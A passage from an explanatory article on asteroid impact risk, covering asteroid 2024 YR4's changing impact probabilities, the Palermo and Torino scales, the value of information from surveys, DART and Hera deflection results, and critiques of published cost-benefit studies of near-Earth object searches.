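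Moonlight then interrupted the observations for about a week. Two new positions, one from each of two telescopes, raised NASA's impact probability to its peak of 3.1% on 18 February. This was the highest probability NASA had recorded for an object of this size or larger. heise online's *Impact risk just over 3 percent* reports that no such object had spent longer above 1%. ESA's figure that day was 2.8% and NEODyS's was 2.3%.

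Measurements from larger telescopes over the next few nights put the Earth in the tail of the distribution and then outside it. On 24 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) announced that the probability had fallen to one in 26,000. On 8 March, analysts formally excluded an Earth impact in 2032 (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025, *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*).

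As the range moved away from the Earth, more of it overlapped the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact rose to 4.3% by June 2025, after the James Webb Space Telescope made a last measurement in May. Ground-based telescopes had lost sight of the asteroid in March, and astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn whether it would hit the Moon.

Webb supplied new measurements two years early, detecting the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was fainter than any near-Earth object previously observed. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the asteroid's predicted position along the line of uncertainty, in kilometres from the Earth. A lunar impact required a position between −260,500 and −257,870. Before the new measurements, the prediction was −269,000, with a standard deviation of 23,000. The impact positions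 were therefore 0.37 to 0.48 standard deviations from the centre, a range that contains 4.2% of a normal distribution, very close to the published figure. Afterwards, the prediction was −280,610, with a standard deviation of 720. The nearest impact position was then 28 standard deviations away, and the probability was zero.

NASA (2026) announced the result on 5 March. It expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km above the Moon's surface and attributes the change to better precision, not to a shift in the orbit. De Wit and colleagues also found no possible Earth impact in the next 100 years.

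Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, may have reached the same answer independently by finding the asteroid in archived images from 2016. If they are right, it will pass 22,001 ± 49 km from the Moon's centre, which agrees with the 22,900 ± 800 km from Webb's measurements. A wrongly matched image can badly distort the calculated orbit, so the identification still needs confirmation, which should be easy in 2028. In 2025, analysts rejected a supposed sighting from 2018 because the asteroid would have been far too faint for the telescope used.

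Radar could have ended the alarm about an Earth impact almost as soon as it began. Borzych reports that Goldstone had a chance to observe the asteroid until about 29 December 2024, but its operators didn't yet know the asteroid mattered. If Arecibo had survived, it could have reached by 2 January the precision that other telescopes didn't reach until June.

De Wit and colleagues calculate that a smaller asteroid on the same orbit, about 10 m across, would have become too faint for telescopes on the ground in early February, with its impact probability still above 1%. As surveys find more objects of this size, more of them will stay on risk lists because nobody can observe them long enough to rule out an impact.

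### The Palermo and Torino scales

A probability alone does not tell an astronomer whether an asteroid deserves attention. A 0.1% chance of an impact by a 5 m object is unimportant, because objects of that size hit frequently anyway. The Palermo scale therefore compares the asteroid's impact probability with the background probability, the chance that some other object of at least the same energy will hit before that date:

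Palermo value = log₁₀(P / (f × T))

Here P is the asteroid's impact probability, f is the background rate per year of impacts at least as energetic, and T is the number of years until the possible impact. A value of 0 means the asteroid's impact is as likely as a background impact of at least that energy during those T years. A value of −2 means it is a hundred times less likely, and +1 means it is ten times more likely.

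When 2024 YR4's probability peaked, P was 0.031 and T was 7.84 years. With Farnocchia's rate of one impact in 5,000 years, the background probability is 7.84/5,000 = 0.00157, and the value is

log₁₀(0.031 / 0.00157) = 1.3

The asteroid was then about 20 times as likely to hit as all other objects of its size or larger combined. The official Palermo scale gives a lower value because it uses a much higher background rate, 0.03 × E^(−0.8) impacts a year of at least E megatons. A stony object 60 m across hitting at 17 km a second has an energy of about 10 megatons, so the official rate is about one impact in 210 years and the value is −0.1. Whether the asteroid's risk was far above the background or close to it therefore depends on a rate that researchers still dispute. Palermo values are more reliable for ranking asteroids of similar size than for deciding whether one is alarming.

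Most entries on the risk lists are far below either value. 2026 WM3, one of the two highest-rated newcomers in November 2026, had a value of −3.5, according to ESA. Its probability of hitting by 2045 was about 1/3,200 of the background probability.

The Torino scale, designed for the public, rates asteroids in whole numbers from 0 to 10 based on the probability and energy of an impact. Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year and usually drop back to 0 within days or weeks. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on 27 January 2025 and stayed there while its impact probability more than doubled. Apophis had a slightly lower peak probability but reached level 4 because it is much larger.

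The Torino scale's whole numbers are easy to report, but they can exaggerate small differences. In the first days after the discovery of 2024 YR4, the three systems' probabilities differed by less than 20%, yet ESA and NEODyS rated the asteroid 1 and NASA rated it 0. The scale also takes little account of the date. Two otherwise identical possible impacts, one in 8 years and one in 80, can have the same Torino level, although the Palermo value of the nearer one would be higher by 1.

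### Announcing a probability that will change

IAWN issues a warning when an object larger than 10 m has an impact probability above 1%. Its notice about 2024 YR4 on 29 January 2025 was the first outside an exercise, and a United Nations office passed it on to member states. A separate group of space agencies normally starts planning a mission when an object larger than 50 m has a probability above 1% of hitting within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met these conditions, but the group decided to wait because observations would continue until April or May and a three-month delay would leave nearly as much time for planning.

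Borzych reports that journalists often asked why the probability kept changing. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of an impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA avoided publishing a map of where the asteroid might fall, because the map would leave out the much larger region of space where the asteroid could pass safely. An amateur published a fairly accurate map, and a newspaper redrew it to cover several extra countries.

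Officials also said that the probability would most likely fall. This was true and useful, but easy to misunderstand. A probability of 3% already includes the 97% chance that later measurements will rule out an impact. Someone who treats it as less than 3% because earlier alarms came to nothing counts that chance twice. A clearer announcement would give the current probability and the range of figures that might follow, as Farnocchia did when he told his colleagues that it would most likely fall below 0.1% within two months but could rise above 20%.

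Old probabilities also continue to circulate. On 28 September 2026, bdnews24.com published *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon*, more than six months after NASA had ruled out a lunar impact. ESA had announced the same result in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Readers can check the date of a published impact probability and look up the current figure on NASA's Sentry page or ESA's risk list.

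## Calculating what a survey is worth before paying for it

A government has to decide whether to pay for a survey before anyone knows what it will find. The most it should pay is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves when the government can learn something before choosing what to do. For an asteroid survey, nearly all of this value comes from the small chance of finding an object on a collision course early enough to act.

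### The decision tree

In *Value of GCR Information*, a paper on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), Barrett (2017) sets out the general form of the choice as a decision tree. The first decision is whether to pay for research, and the second is whether to pay to reduce the risk. Someone who skips the research has to make the second decision without knowing whether the risk is high or low.

Asteroids are a special case because nobody can deflect an undiscovered object. Without a survey, the only options are to do nothing or to take general precautions such as storing food. Barrett puts the cost of a year's food for 7 billion people at $1.8 trillion. The 2017 estimate of the loss from undiscovered asteroids, $757 million a year, comes to about $76 billion over a century, so asteroids alone would not justify the stockpile.

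Astronomers conducting a survey may find an object that is going to hit, and governments can then deflect it, evacuate the area or do nothing. Astronomers may also find no such object, either because there is none or because the survey missed it.

Analysts value a decision tree by starting with the last decision and working backwards. Suppose an impact would cause a loss L, a deflection mission costs M, and the mission works with probability s. If governments do nothing, they lose L. If they launch the mission, they pay M and still have a 1 − s chance of losing L, so their expected cost is M + (1 − s)L. Launching therefore lowers the expected cost by sL − M.

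Governments get this benefit only if an undiscovered object is going to hit within the period, which has probability P, and the survey finds it in time, which has probability q. The break-even cost of the survey is therefore

P × q × (sL − M)

Information has value only if at least one possible result would change what people do. If sL is less than M, governments would do nothing even after finding the object, so this part of the survey's value is zero. That could happen with a small asteroid heading for an empty stretch of ocean, or with a comet that arrives too soon for any mission to reach it.

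Stokes and colleagues instead define the benefit as the hazard from undiscovered objects before the survey minus the hazard afterwards. By this definition, finding a harmless asteroid is a benefit in itself, because it removes uncertainty. Over a fixed period, the benefit equals P × q × L, which is the break-even formula with s = 1 and M = 0. They write that a mission "could presumably" prevent the impact of any catalogued object. Their figures are therefore upper limits on what cataloguing is worth to someone who cares only about preventing damage.

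### An illustrative case

Suppose P is 0.3% a century, q is 0.9, s is 0.8, L is $1 trillion and M is $2 billion. These are round numbers for illustration, but P is close to the 1 in 430 chance of an impact by an undiscovered object larger than 140 m. At the values Stokes and colleagues used for lives and property, $1 trillion corresponds to about 260,000 deaths and the accompanying destruction. The break-even cost is

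0.003 × 0.9 × (0.8 × $1,000 billion − $2 billion) = $2.15 billion

The table gives the same result branch by branch, leaving out the price of the survey and the branches with no impact.

| Branch | Chance in a century | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey, impact | 0.3% | $1,000 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Survey misses the object | 0.03% | $1,000 billion | $0.30 billion |
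| Survey finds it, deflection works | 0.216% | $2 billion | $0.004 billion |
| Survey finds it, deflection fails | 0.054% | $1,002 billion | $0.54 billion |

The survey reduces the expected cost from $3.00 billion to $0.85 billion, so it is worth up to about $2.2 billion. This calculation already includes the 99.7% chance that the survey will find nothing to deflect, so that outcome would not show that buying it was a mistake.

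A perfect survey, with q = 1, would be worth $2.4 billion. Barrett recommends calculating this figure, the expected value of perfect information, first, because it is an upper limit on what any real research could be worth. If a proposed survey costs more than that, there is no need to estimate q.

The formula also assumes that governments launch only when they are sure the object will hit, but the impact probability p may still be low when the spacecraft has to leave. A launch is worthwhile if p × sL exceeds M, which here means a p above 0.25%. Launching early, however, means sending some missions to asteroids that would have missed. If governments launched whenever p reached 1%, they would send about 100 missions for each real impactor. That would raise the mission cost per impactor from $2 billion to $200 billion and lower the survey's value to $1.6 billion. Waiting until p reached 10%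 would bring the value back to $2.1 billion, provided there was still time to deflect the asteroid.

### The effect of discounting

The government pays for the survey now, but the impact it might prevent could be 90 years away. Economists usually discount future benefits, partly because money not spent today could earn a return. If the risk is spread evenly over T years and the discount rate is r, the average discount factor is

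(1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT)

At 3% a year over a century, this is 0.317, which reduces the survey's value from $2.15 billion to $0.68 billion.

Discounting can change whether a telescope is worth buying. Stokes and colleagues estimated that a 1 m infrared space telescope would cost $1.2 billion to build and run for ten years. In the illustrative case, it is worth buying without discounting but not at a discount rate of 3%. The break-even rate is about 1.3%.

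Even $0.68 billion is too high if the survey and the mission take time. If they take ten years in total, they cannot prevent an impact in the first decade. Only a tenth of the possible impacts fall in that decade, but they are discounted the least, so excluding them lowers the value by 27%, to $0.50 billion.

There are also arguments for a lower rate. At 3%, a death a century from now counts for only about a twentieth of a death today, which many people reject on moral grounds. The loss from an impact may also grow as cities expand and people become richer. If L grew by 2% a year, this would cancel most of the discounting, and the survey would be worth about $1.4 billion, again more than the telescope costs. An analyst should therefore state the discount rate and the growth rate together, since the result depends mostly on the difference between them.

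### Which assumptions matter most

The mission cost, M, has little effect on the survey's value because it is tiny compared with sL. Raising M tenfold, to $20 billion, lowers the undiscounted value only from $2.15 billion to $2.11 billion. The value is therefore almost proportional to each of the other four quantities, the most important of which is also the least well known.

P is uncertain by perhaps a factor of two for objects larger than 140 m. The probabilities q and s cannot exceed 1, so even perfect deflection would add only 25% to the value, but L has no such limit. The table shows the survey's value, discounted at 3%, for a range of losses and chances of success.

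| Loss from the impact | s = 0.4 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.07 billion | $0.08 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.34 billion | $0.68 billion | $0.85 billion |
| $10 trillion | $3.4 billion | $6.8 billion | $8.6 billion |

At a 3% discount rate and with a loss of $1 trillion, the $1.2 billion telescope is not worth its price for any value of s. If s is 0.8, the loss would have to be about $1.8 trillion for the telescope to break even, or $570 billion without discounting.

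Much of the uncertainty about L comes from the value placed on a life. If we used the US value for all 260,000 deaths instead of the much lower world average, L would rise to $3.2 trillion and the discounted value of the survey to $2.2 billion, which would reverse the decision again. Palley, Jose and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a far more detailed model in *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*. Their tree has more than 200 branches, and the value of a life was still the most important factor, according to the Darden School of Business, where one of the researchers teaches.

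Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes asteroid risk as extremely quantifiable compared with other global catastrophic risks. That is fair for P, which comes from counting asteroids, but not for L. When asked for the optimal approach to the survey and to deflection, the National Research Council concluded that no definition of "optimal" would be universally acceptable, because there are too many plausible ways to choose and weight the variables.

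Research that reduces uncertainty about these inputs can also have value. In Barrett's worked example, a decision-maker compares spending $7.5 billion on asteroid tracking and deflection with spending $1.8 trillion on the food stockpile. Barrett calculates that perfect information about the risks and about how well each measure works would be worth $400 million. Including nuclear war among the risks raises the figure to $2 billion, because stored food would also help after a war.

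The $400 million is hard to accept as a value of information in the strict sense. When the model leaves out nuclear war, tracking and deflection is the better buy in 99.9% of Barrett's simulations, so more research would almost never change the choice. Barrett's formula can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same. The $2 billion has a stronger basis, because when the model includes nuclear war, the stockpile is the better buy in 80% of simulations and tracking in 20%, so research could well change the choice.

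### What DART and Hera show about deflection

The only full-scale test of deflection is NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). On 26 September 2022 the spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a 151 m moon of the asteroid Didymos, at more than 6 km a second. Neither body threatened Earth. The collision changed the moon's orbital speed by 2.6 mm a second, as Nugent and colleagues report, and shortened its 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes.

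*Momentum transfer coefficient constraints for the 2024 PDC25 Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (2025) gives the standard formula for such a collision:

change in speed ≈ β × m × v / (mass of the asteroid)

Here m is the spacecraft's mass, v is its speed relative to the asteroid, and β is the momentum enhancement factor. The collision throws debris backwards, and the recoil pushes the asteroid forwards. The debris adds no momentum if β is 1, and adds more than the spacecraft does if β is above 2.

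A change of 2.6 mm a second is tiny, but its effect builds up. It slightly alters the length of the asteroid's year, and on a roughly circular orbit the asteroid drifts from its old position at about three times the change in speed. Moving it by one Earth radius would take

6,378 km / (3 × 2.6 mm a second) ≈ 26 years

With only ten years' notice, the same push would move the asteroid about 2,500 km, so planners would need to push it 2.6 times as hard. Nugent and colleagues therefore consider such a mission plausible for an asteroid of about this size only with years to decades of notice.

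The asteroid's size matters even more than the warning time, because the same spacecraft would change the speed of an asteroid twice as wide by only an eighth as much. A 1 km asteroid is about 290 times as heavy as Dimorphos, so DART is weak evidence about whether we could deflect the large asteroids that account for most of the expected loss.

Researchers have disagreed about β because nobody had measured the mass of Dimorphos. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) gives a β of 2.2 if the moon's density is 1,500 kg per cubic metre and 4.9 if it is 3,300. In *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated β without assuming a mass. They simulated the debris and adjusted the simulation until it matched images from the Hubble Space Telescope and from a small spacecraft that flew past minutes after the collision. They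 found a β of 2.13 ± 0.19, which implies a density of about 1,435 kg per cubic metre.

Deflecting a real threat means changing its path around the Sun. Song and colleagues calculate a β of 2.04 ± 0.19 for the motion of the whole Didymos system, which agrees with the 2.0 ± 0.3 that other researchers obtained by tracking the system's position. In one representative simulation, debris moving faster than 1 m a second made up only 4% of the ejected mass but provided 71% of the extra push on Dimorphos. A modest difference in the amount of fast debris could therefore change β considerably.

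That makes it risky to assume the same β for another asteroid. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) notes that the high value may reflect the properties of Dimorphos, since gravity and material strength affect how debris escapes. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) found that boulders also carried momentum sideways, in amounts uncertain by a factor of two to three. If planners counted on a β of 2 and the true value was 1, the asteroid would get half the push they expected. They could design for a β of 1, but would then need a heavier spacecraft or multiple spacecraft.

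ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Didymos in November 2026 to examine the results. Its first images, taken from 25 to 30 km away, show that a stadium-sized crater has flattened one face of Dimorphos across its whole width, while other boulder-covered regions look unchanged (ESA's December newsletter). *The Asteroid Framing Cameras on ESA's Hera mission* (2026) explains that designing a response to a dangerous asteroid requires such close study. Hera can test the density that Song and colleagues predict, and therefore their value of β.

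One success in one attempt is weak evidence about s. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of success is two in three, and the 95% interval runs from 16% to 99%. The test was also easier than a real deflection, because NASA chose the target and the date and did not need to move the asteroid by any particular distance. An s of 0.8 is compatible with this record but is still an assumption.

Governments can raise s by sending more than one mission. The Outer Space Institute's description of an ideal response includes backup missions for both reconnaissance and deflection. If two missions each had an 80% chance of success, and their chances of failure were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 96%. The survey in the illustrative case would then be worth $2.6 billion, even with M doubled to $4 billion. The benefit would be smaller if both missions could fail for the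 same reason, such as a wrong estimate of the asteroid's mass.

### Short warning and evacuation

A survey can also detect an asteroid too late to deflect it but early enough for people to leave. *An Early Warning System for Asteroid Impact* (2010) proposed the Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System (ATLAS), which later discovered 2024 YR4, for this purpose. The proposed system had eight wide-field telescopes that would scan the visible sky twice a night and show exactly where and when an asteroid would hit.

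Stokes and colleagues count a warning as useful if it comes between six days and a year before the impact. US emergency guidance allows 72 hours for planning an evacuation, and the evacuation itself takes more time. They assume a timely evacuation prevents all deaths and injuries but no property damage. They count no benefit from warning of an impact with global effects, because leaving the impact site would not protect people from a worldwide famine.

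At their values, deaths make up 54% of the loss, or $540 billion in the illustrative case. Suppose the survey gives only a short warning for 5% of impactors, and that evacuation saves 90% of the people at a cost of $10 billion. The warning is then worth

0.003 × 0.05 × (0.9 × $540 billion − $10 billion) = $0.07 billion

This is about 3% of the value of deflection. Evacuation is worth more as a fallback when a deflection mission fails. Such a failure has a probability of 0.054%, and the fallback adds $0.26 billion. Together, the two uses of evacuation raise the discounted value of the survey from $0.68 billion to $0.79 billion, which is still less than the telescope costs.

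For smaller asteroids, warning can be worth more than cataloguing. In the simulation of impactors described earlier, the Rubin Observatory found half of those between 50 and 140 m across before they hit, but it found only 10% of them more than a year ahead. If the 40% found within a year of impact left enough time to evacuate, warning would prevent about 19% of the total loss (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.54), compared with 8% for deflection (0.1 × 0.8). The advantage would shrink if many of those warnings came less than six days before impact.

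Cataloguing and warning also favour different telescopes. Stokes and colleagues found that space telescopes near the Earth gave better warning than similar ones in Venus-like orbits, because they were closer to approaching asteroids. A catalogue remains useful for decades, whereas a warning system protects people only while it is running. The value of warning also falls as the catalogue grows, because fewer impactors remain undiscovered.

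### Completeness and the cost of delay

Each successful survey reduces the value of the next one. If the survey in the illustrative case finds 90% of the undiscovered objects and none is on a collision course, P falls from 0.3% to 0.03%. A second survey with the same q would be worth $0.22 billion, or $0.07 billion after discounting. In practice, its q would probably be lower, because the remaining objects are the hardest to see.

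Returns also diminish within a single survey. A new telescope quickly finds the objects already bright enough to detect, but finds smaller and darker ones only when they come closer. Stokes and colleagues calculated that, with the 1 m infrared telescope, surveys would have removed 84% of the uncertainty about impacts with less than global effects after five years, 90% after ten and 94% after twenty. The second decade would therefore add less than the five years before it.

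Delaying a survey by a year is worthwhile if the interest saved exceeds the expected losses from the delay. In the illustrative case, the survey prevents an average of $21.5 million of loss a year once it is complete. Postponing a $1.2 billion purchase for a year saves about $37 million at 3% interest, so waiting is cheaper.

The 2017 estimate of the total risk leads to the opposite answer. The team forecast that a better survey would reduce expected deaths from 180 a year to fewer than 80. That proportion implies it would find the objects responsible for at least $420 million of the $757 million annual risk from undiscovered objects. With an s of 0.8, each year of delay would cost about $340 million, nine times the interest saved. The answers differ because the 2017 estimate includes impacts with global effects, which the illustrative case leaves out. A spacecraft like DART could not move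 most asteroids large enough to have such effects, so s may be lower than 0.8, but buying the survey now would be worthwhile even if s were only 0.09.

Delay can also make deflection harder. *The Deflector Selector* (2018) points out that a deflection technology is useless if developing it takes longer than the time between discovery and impact. Even if a spacecraft is ready, the push required is inversely proportional to the time between its arrival at the asteroid and the impact. If an asteroid is going to hit Earth in 2060, a spacecraft that reaches it in 2045 has to push it twice as hard as one that reaches it in 2030.

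## Published cost-benefit studies and the budget decisions

Published studies of asteroid surveys mostly give similar estimates of how likely a large impact is. Their assumptions about how often a warning would prevent the damage differ by a factor of 20, and a new telescope looks like a bargain or a poor investment depending on which assumption is used. The US Congress and NASA have adopted some of the studies' goals but have been much slower to fund them.

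### The NASA studies of 2003 and 2017

In 2002 astronomers were making good progress in finding asteroids larger than 1 km, and NASA asked a team of specialists whether to extend the search to smaller ones. NASA published the team's report, *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects*, in 2003. Stokes and colleagues repeated the study in 2017 with better data on asteroids, impact damage and telescopes.

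Both teams compared the cost of a search with the reduction in the hazard from undiscovered objects. In the 2017 version, the hazard H is the sum over all sizes of

fraction undiscovered × expected number of impacts × damage per impact

and the benefit of a new search system, as defined earlier, is H before adding it minus H afterwards.

The damage includes deaths, injuries and property loss, valued in money as described earlier. A telescope reduces only the undiscovered fraction. If undiscovered asteroids of a certain size cause an expected loss of $100 million a year, a telescope that finds half of them provides a benefit of $50 million a year, even if none of them was ever going to hit Earth.

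Both teams recommended a goal of removing 90% of the risk from impacts too small to have global effects. This requires finding 90% of potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 m. Their other results differ considerably.

| | 2003 study | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from undiscovered objects | About 300 (in 2008) | About 180 (in 2023) |
| Share from local damage on land | 17% | 5% |
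| Share from tsunamis | 53% | About 1% |
| Share from global effects | 30% | 95% |
| Deaths a year after the search | Under 30 | Under 80 |
| Cost of suitable systems | $236–397 million | $750 million to $2 billion |
| Time needed | 7–20 years | 9–25 years |

In the 2003 study, impacts with less than global effects accounted for about 210 of the 300 deaths a year. In the 2017 study, they accounted for about 10 of the 180. Most of the drop came from a lower estimate of tsunami damage, and the 2003 study had used tsunami "casualties" as a stand-in for lost property. The estimated risk that the 140 m goal was meant to reduce had therefore shrunk by about 95%, but the goal stayed the same. By 2017, most of the expected benefit came from the much larger asteroids that the same telescopes would also find.

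The 2017 report is inconsistent about how many of those larger asteroids a new search would find. According to its summary, the search would remove "essentially all" of the remaining global risk, a sentence much like one in the 2003 report. In the main text, the team expects the search to halve that risk. Only the second statement fits the team's final total of just under 80 deaths a year, since half of the 171 deaths a year from global effects is about 86. Removing nearly all of the global risk would leave only a few deaths a year.

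The estimated cost also rose. By Stokes and colleagues' inflation adjustment, prices increased by about 40% between the two studies, so the 2003 range equals about $340–570 million in 2017 dollars. The 2017 range is two to four times as high. One reason is that the 2003 team thought ground-based telescopes could complete the survey within 20 years, whereas the 2017 team found that none of the ground-based systems it studied could do so in under 25.

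### What the benefit-cost ratios favour

Stokes and colleagues calculated benefit-cost ratios for 27 new telescopes or combinations of telescopes. The table shows six of them and, for comparison, the surveys that already existed. The costs of the two ground telescopes are worked out from their benefits and ratios. L1 is the point 1.5 million km from the Earth towards the Sun.

| System | Cost | Benefit in first five years | Benefit-cost ratio | Smaller-impact risk removed after ten years |
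|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m telescope on the ground | $80 million | $1,455 million | 17.7 | 64% |
| 4 m telescope on the ground | $140 million | $1,655 million | 11.9 | 66% |
| 20 cm infrared, on a communications satellite | $236 million | $1,498 million | 6.3 | 74% |
| 50 cm infrared at L1 | $766 million | $2,522 million | 3.3 | 87% |
| 1 m infrared at L1 | $1,226 million | $2,528 million | 2.1 | 90% |
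| 1 m infrared in a Venus-like orbit | $2,327 million | $1,549 million | 0.7 | 79% |
| Existing surveys only | – | $332 million | – | 61% |

The ground telescopes have the best benefit-cost ratios because they are cheap, but about a third of the risk from smaller impacts would remain after ten years. The 2 m telescope does only three percentage points better than the existing surveys. Space telescopes find asteroids faster because they can observe for more of the day and clouds don't block their view.

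The team concludes that every system's benefits match or exceed its cost within a year or two, but the team's own table is less favourable. Of the 17 space telescopes that would work alone, eight break even in their second year, four in their third and four in their fourth. The most expensive, in the Venus-like orbit, has recovered only 70% of its cost after five years.

When a government can afford any of the options but needs only one, benefit minus cost is a better guide than the ratio of benefit to cost. After five years, the difference is about $1.4 billion for the 2 m ground telescope and $1.8 billion for the 50 cm infrared telescope, although the ground telescope's ratio is five times as high. By the same test, the 1 m infrared telescope is a poor choice, because it costs $460 million more than the 50 cm one and adds only $6 million in benefits over five years. Its main advantage is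 that it reaches the 90% goal in ten years, while the smaller telescope narrowly misses it.

There are two reasons to read the ratios cautiously. First, they include the benefit of discoveries that existing surveys might have made anyway, although subtracting the $332 million in the last row only lowers the ratio for the 1 m telescope at L1 from 2.1 to 1.8. Second, and more importantly, about 90% of that telescope's five-year benefit comes from impacts with global effects, whose death toll is the least certain part of the estimate. If we count only smaller impacts, its ten-year benefit is $652 million, about half its cost.

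### Newberry's cost per life saved

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a working draft from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, looked mainly at surveys that governments had already paid for. The formula is

cost per life saved = cost / (P × D × A)

where P is the chance of an impact in the next century, D is the number of deaths it would cause and A is the chance that finding the asteroid in advance would avert them. P describes what people knew before the surveys began, since the aim is to judge whether starting them was a good decision.

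For asteroids 1 to 10 km across, Newberry takes P as 1 in 5,000 and D as 1.9 billion, a quarter of the world's population. A is 1 in 20. With $600 million spent, the result is

$600 million / (1/5,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) = $600 million / 19,000 ≈ $31,600 per life

Newberry compares the surveys' cost per life saved with about $9 million, a typical government value for a statistical life, and with about $3,500, the cost of saving a life through the most effective charities. Asteroid surveys were an excellent use of money by the government standard, but saving a life through them cost about nine times as much as through the charities.

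The comparison with charities depends on which spending we include. Newberry cites an estimate that the surveys cost only $70 million up to 2013, but warns that the figure may be incomplete. By then, astronomers had already found more than 90% of the asteroids larger than 1 km. Dividing $70 million by 90% of the 19,000 lives gives about $4,100 per life, close to the charity figure. Most of the $600 million was spent later, mainly on finding smaller objects, and the calculation doesn't include the benefits of finding those.

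A second version of the estimate covers human extinction. Newberry assumes that an asteroid larger than 10 km has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting in a century and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it does. If 10¹⁴ people would otherwise live in the future, the expected loss per impact is 10¹² lives and the surveys cost $18,000 per life saved. If humanity would otherwise spread through the solar system and 10²⁷ people would live in the future, each dollar saves about 500 million lives. Newberry calls these figures tentative upper bounds on cost-effectiveness.

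### Errors in the forward-looking estimates

Newberry also estimates the value of finding the remaining asteroids. The chance of an impact by an undiscovered asteroid 1 to 10 km across is about 1 in 120,000 a century, which gives nearly 16,000 expected deaths. Newberry assumes that spending another $1.2 billion would reduce that number almost to zero, at a cost of $75,000 per life saved.

This calculation leaves out A. Finding an asteroid saves nobody unless someone can then do something about it, and the estimate for past surveys allowed only a 1 in 20 chance of that. Including the same factor gives

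$1.2 billion / (1/120,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) ≈ $1.5 million per life

The forward-looking extinction estimate, about $1,800 per life, also omits A and appears to omit the 1% chance that a 10 km impact would cause extinction. Newberry describes its starting probability, 1 in 150 million, as the chance of an impact that leads to extinction, which would already include the 1%. But the corresponding figure for past surveys, 1 in 1.5 million, was the chance of any impact by an object this large, and the two figures probably measure the same thing. The table shows the effect of treating all four estimates the same way.

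| Estimate | Published cost per life | If detection always averts the deaths | If it averts them 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past surveys, 1–10 km asteroids | $31,600 | $1,600 | $31,600 |
| Future surveys, 1–10 km asteroids | $75,000 | $75,000 | $1.5 million |
| Past surveys, extinction | $18,000 | $900 | $18,000 |
| Future surveys, extinction | $1,800 | $180,000 | $3.6 million |

The published extinction figures imply that future surveys are ten times as cost-effective as past ones, even though astronomers have very probably found every near-Earth asteroid larger than 10 km. Comparing the two figures would have revealed the problem. With consistent assumptions, future surveys are 200 times less cost-effective than past ones. For 1 to 10 km asteroids, they are 48 times less cost-effective, because the remaining risk is 24 times lower and the assumed cost is twice as high.

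At $1.5 million per life saved, a further survey would still cost less than the $2.08 million at which Stokes and colleagues value a life. If the survey only halved the remaining risk, as they expect, the cost would rise to about $3 million per life and exceed that value. Either cost would be well below the US value of about $9 million per life, but hundreds of times what the best charities spend to save one.

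Newberry also considers searching for comets and puts their chance of causing a catastrophe at about 1 in 120,000 per century, the same as for the remaining asteroids. Comets would then make up half of the remaining risk, compared with about an eighth on the 2017 figures. Neither study recommends a comet survey.

### Whether a warning would prevent the damage

The studies agree closely about the size of the remaining risk. The 180 deaths a year in the 2017 study amount to 18,000 over a century, and Newberry's figures imply about 16,000. They disagree about what happens once astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course:

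| Study | What it values | Chance that a warning prevents the loss | Cost of deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA (2003) and Stokes and colleagues | Possible future search systems | In effect, 100% | Left out |
| Newberry | Past surveys, with a rough estimate for future ones | 5% | Left out |
| Matheny | A hypothetical programme to find and deflect asteroids | Part of the estimate | Included |

Stokes and colleagues exclude ways of stopping an asteroid from their study, but they value each discovery as if it prevented the damage. Newberry's 5% is a placeholder for the combined chance that deflection, shelters or other preparations would work. Newberry did not examine it further because the evidence was poor, since nobody had ever averted an impact, and because detailed discussion of deflection might give dangerous information to someone who would misuse it.

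Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) takes a third approach. According to Newberry, Matheny estimated the cost-effectiveness of a plan to detect all near-Earth asteroids over a century and deflect any that threatened the Earth. The central estimate includes the costs and benefits of deflection. This is closest to the decision a government would face, because a catalogue saves few lives unless threatening asteroids can be deflected, and deflecting them requires finding them first. But the plan was hypothetical, so its cost is much less certain than the amount already spent on surveys.

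Assuming a success rate of 5% instead of 100% reverses the conclusions of the 2017 study. If we multiply all the study's benefits by 0.05, even the 2 m ground telescope's benefit-cost ratio drops from 17.7 to 0.9, and none of the 27 systems breaks even within five years. The 1 m infrared telescope at L1 needs a success rate of about 49% to break even in that time.

Neither extreme is realistic for asteroids of every size. Newberry wrote before DART, whose success suggests that a well-planned mission has much more than a 5% chance of deflecting a 150 m asteroid. But moving a 1 km asteroid by one Earth radius would take about 150 similar collisions, even with 50 years' notice. Governments would probably have to use a nuclear explosive instead, which nobody has tested on an asteroid.

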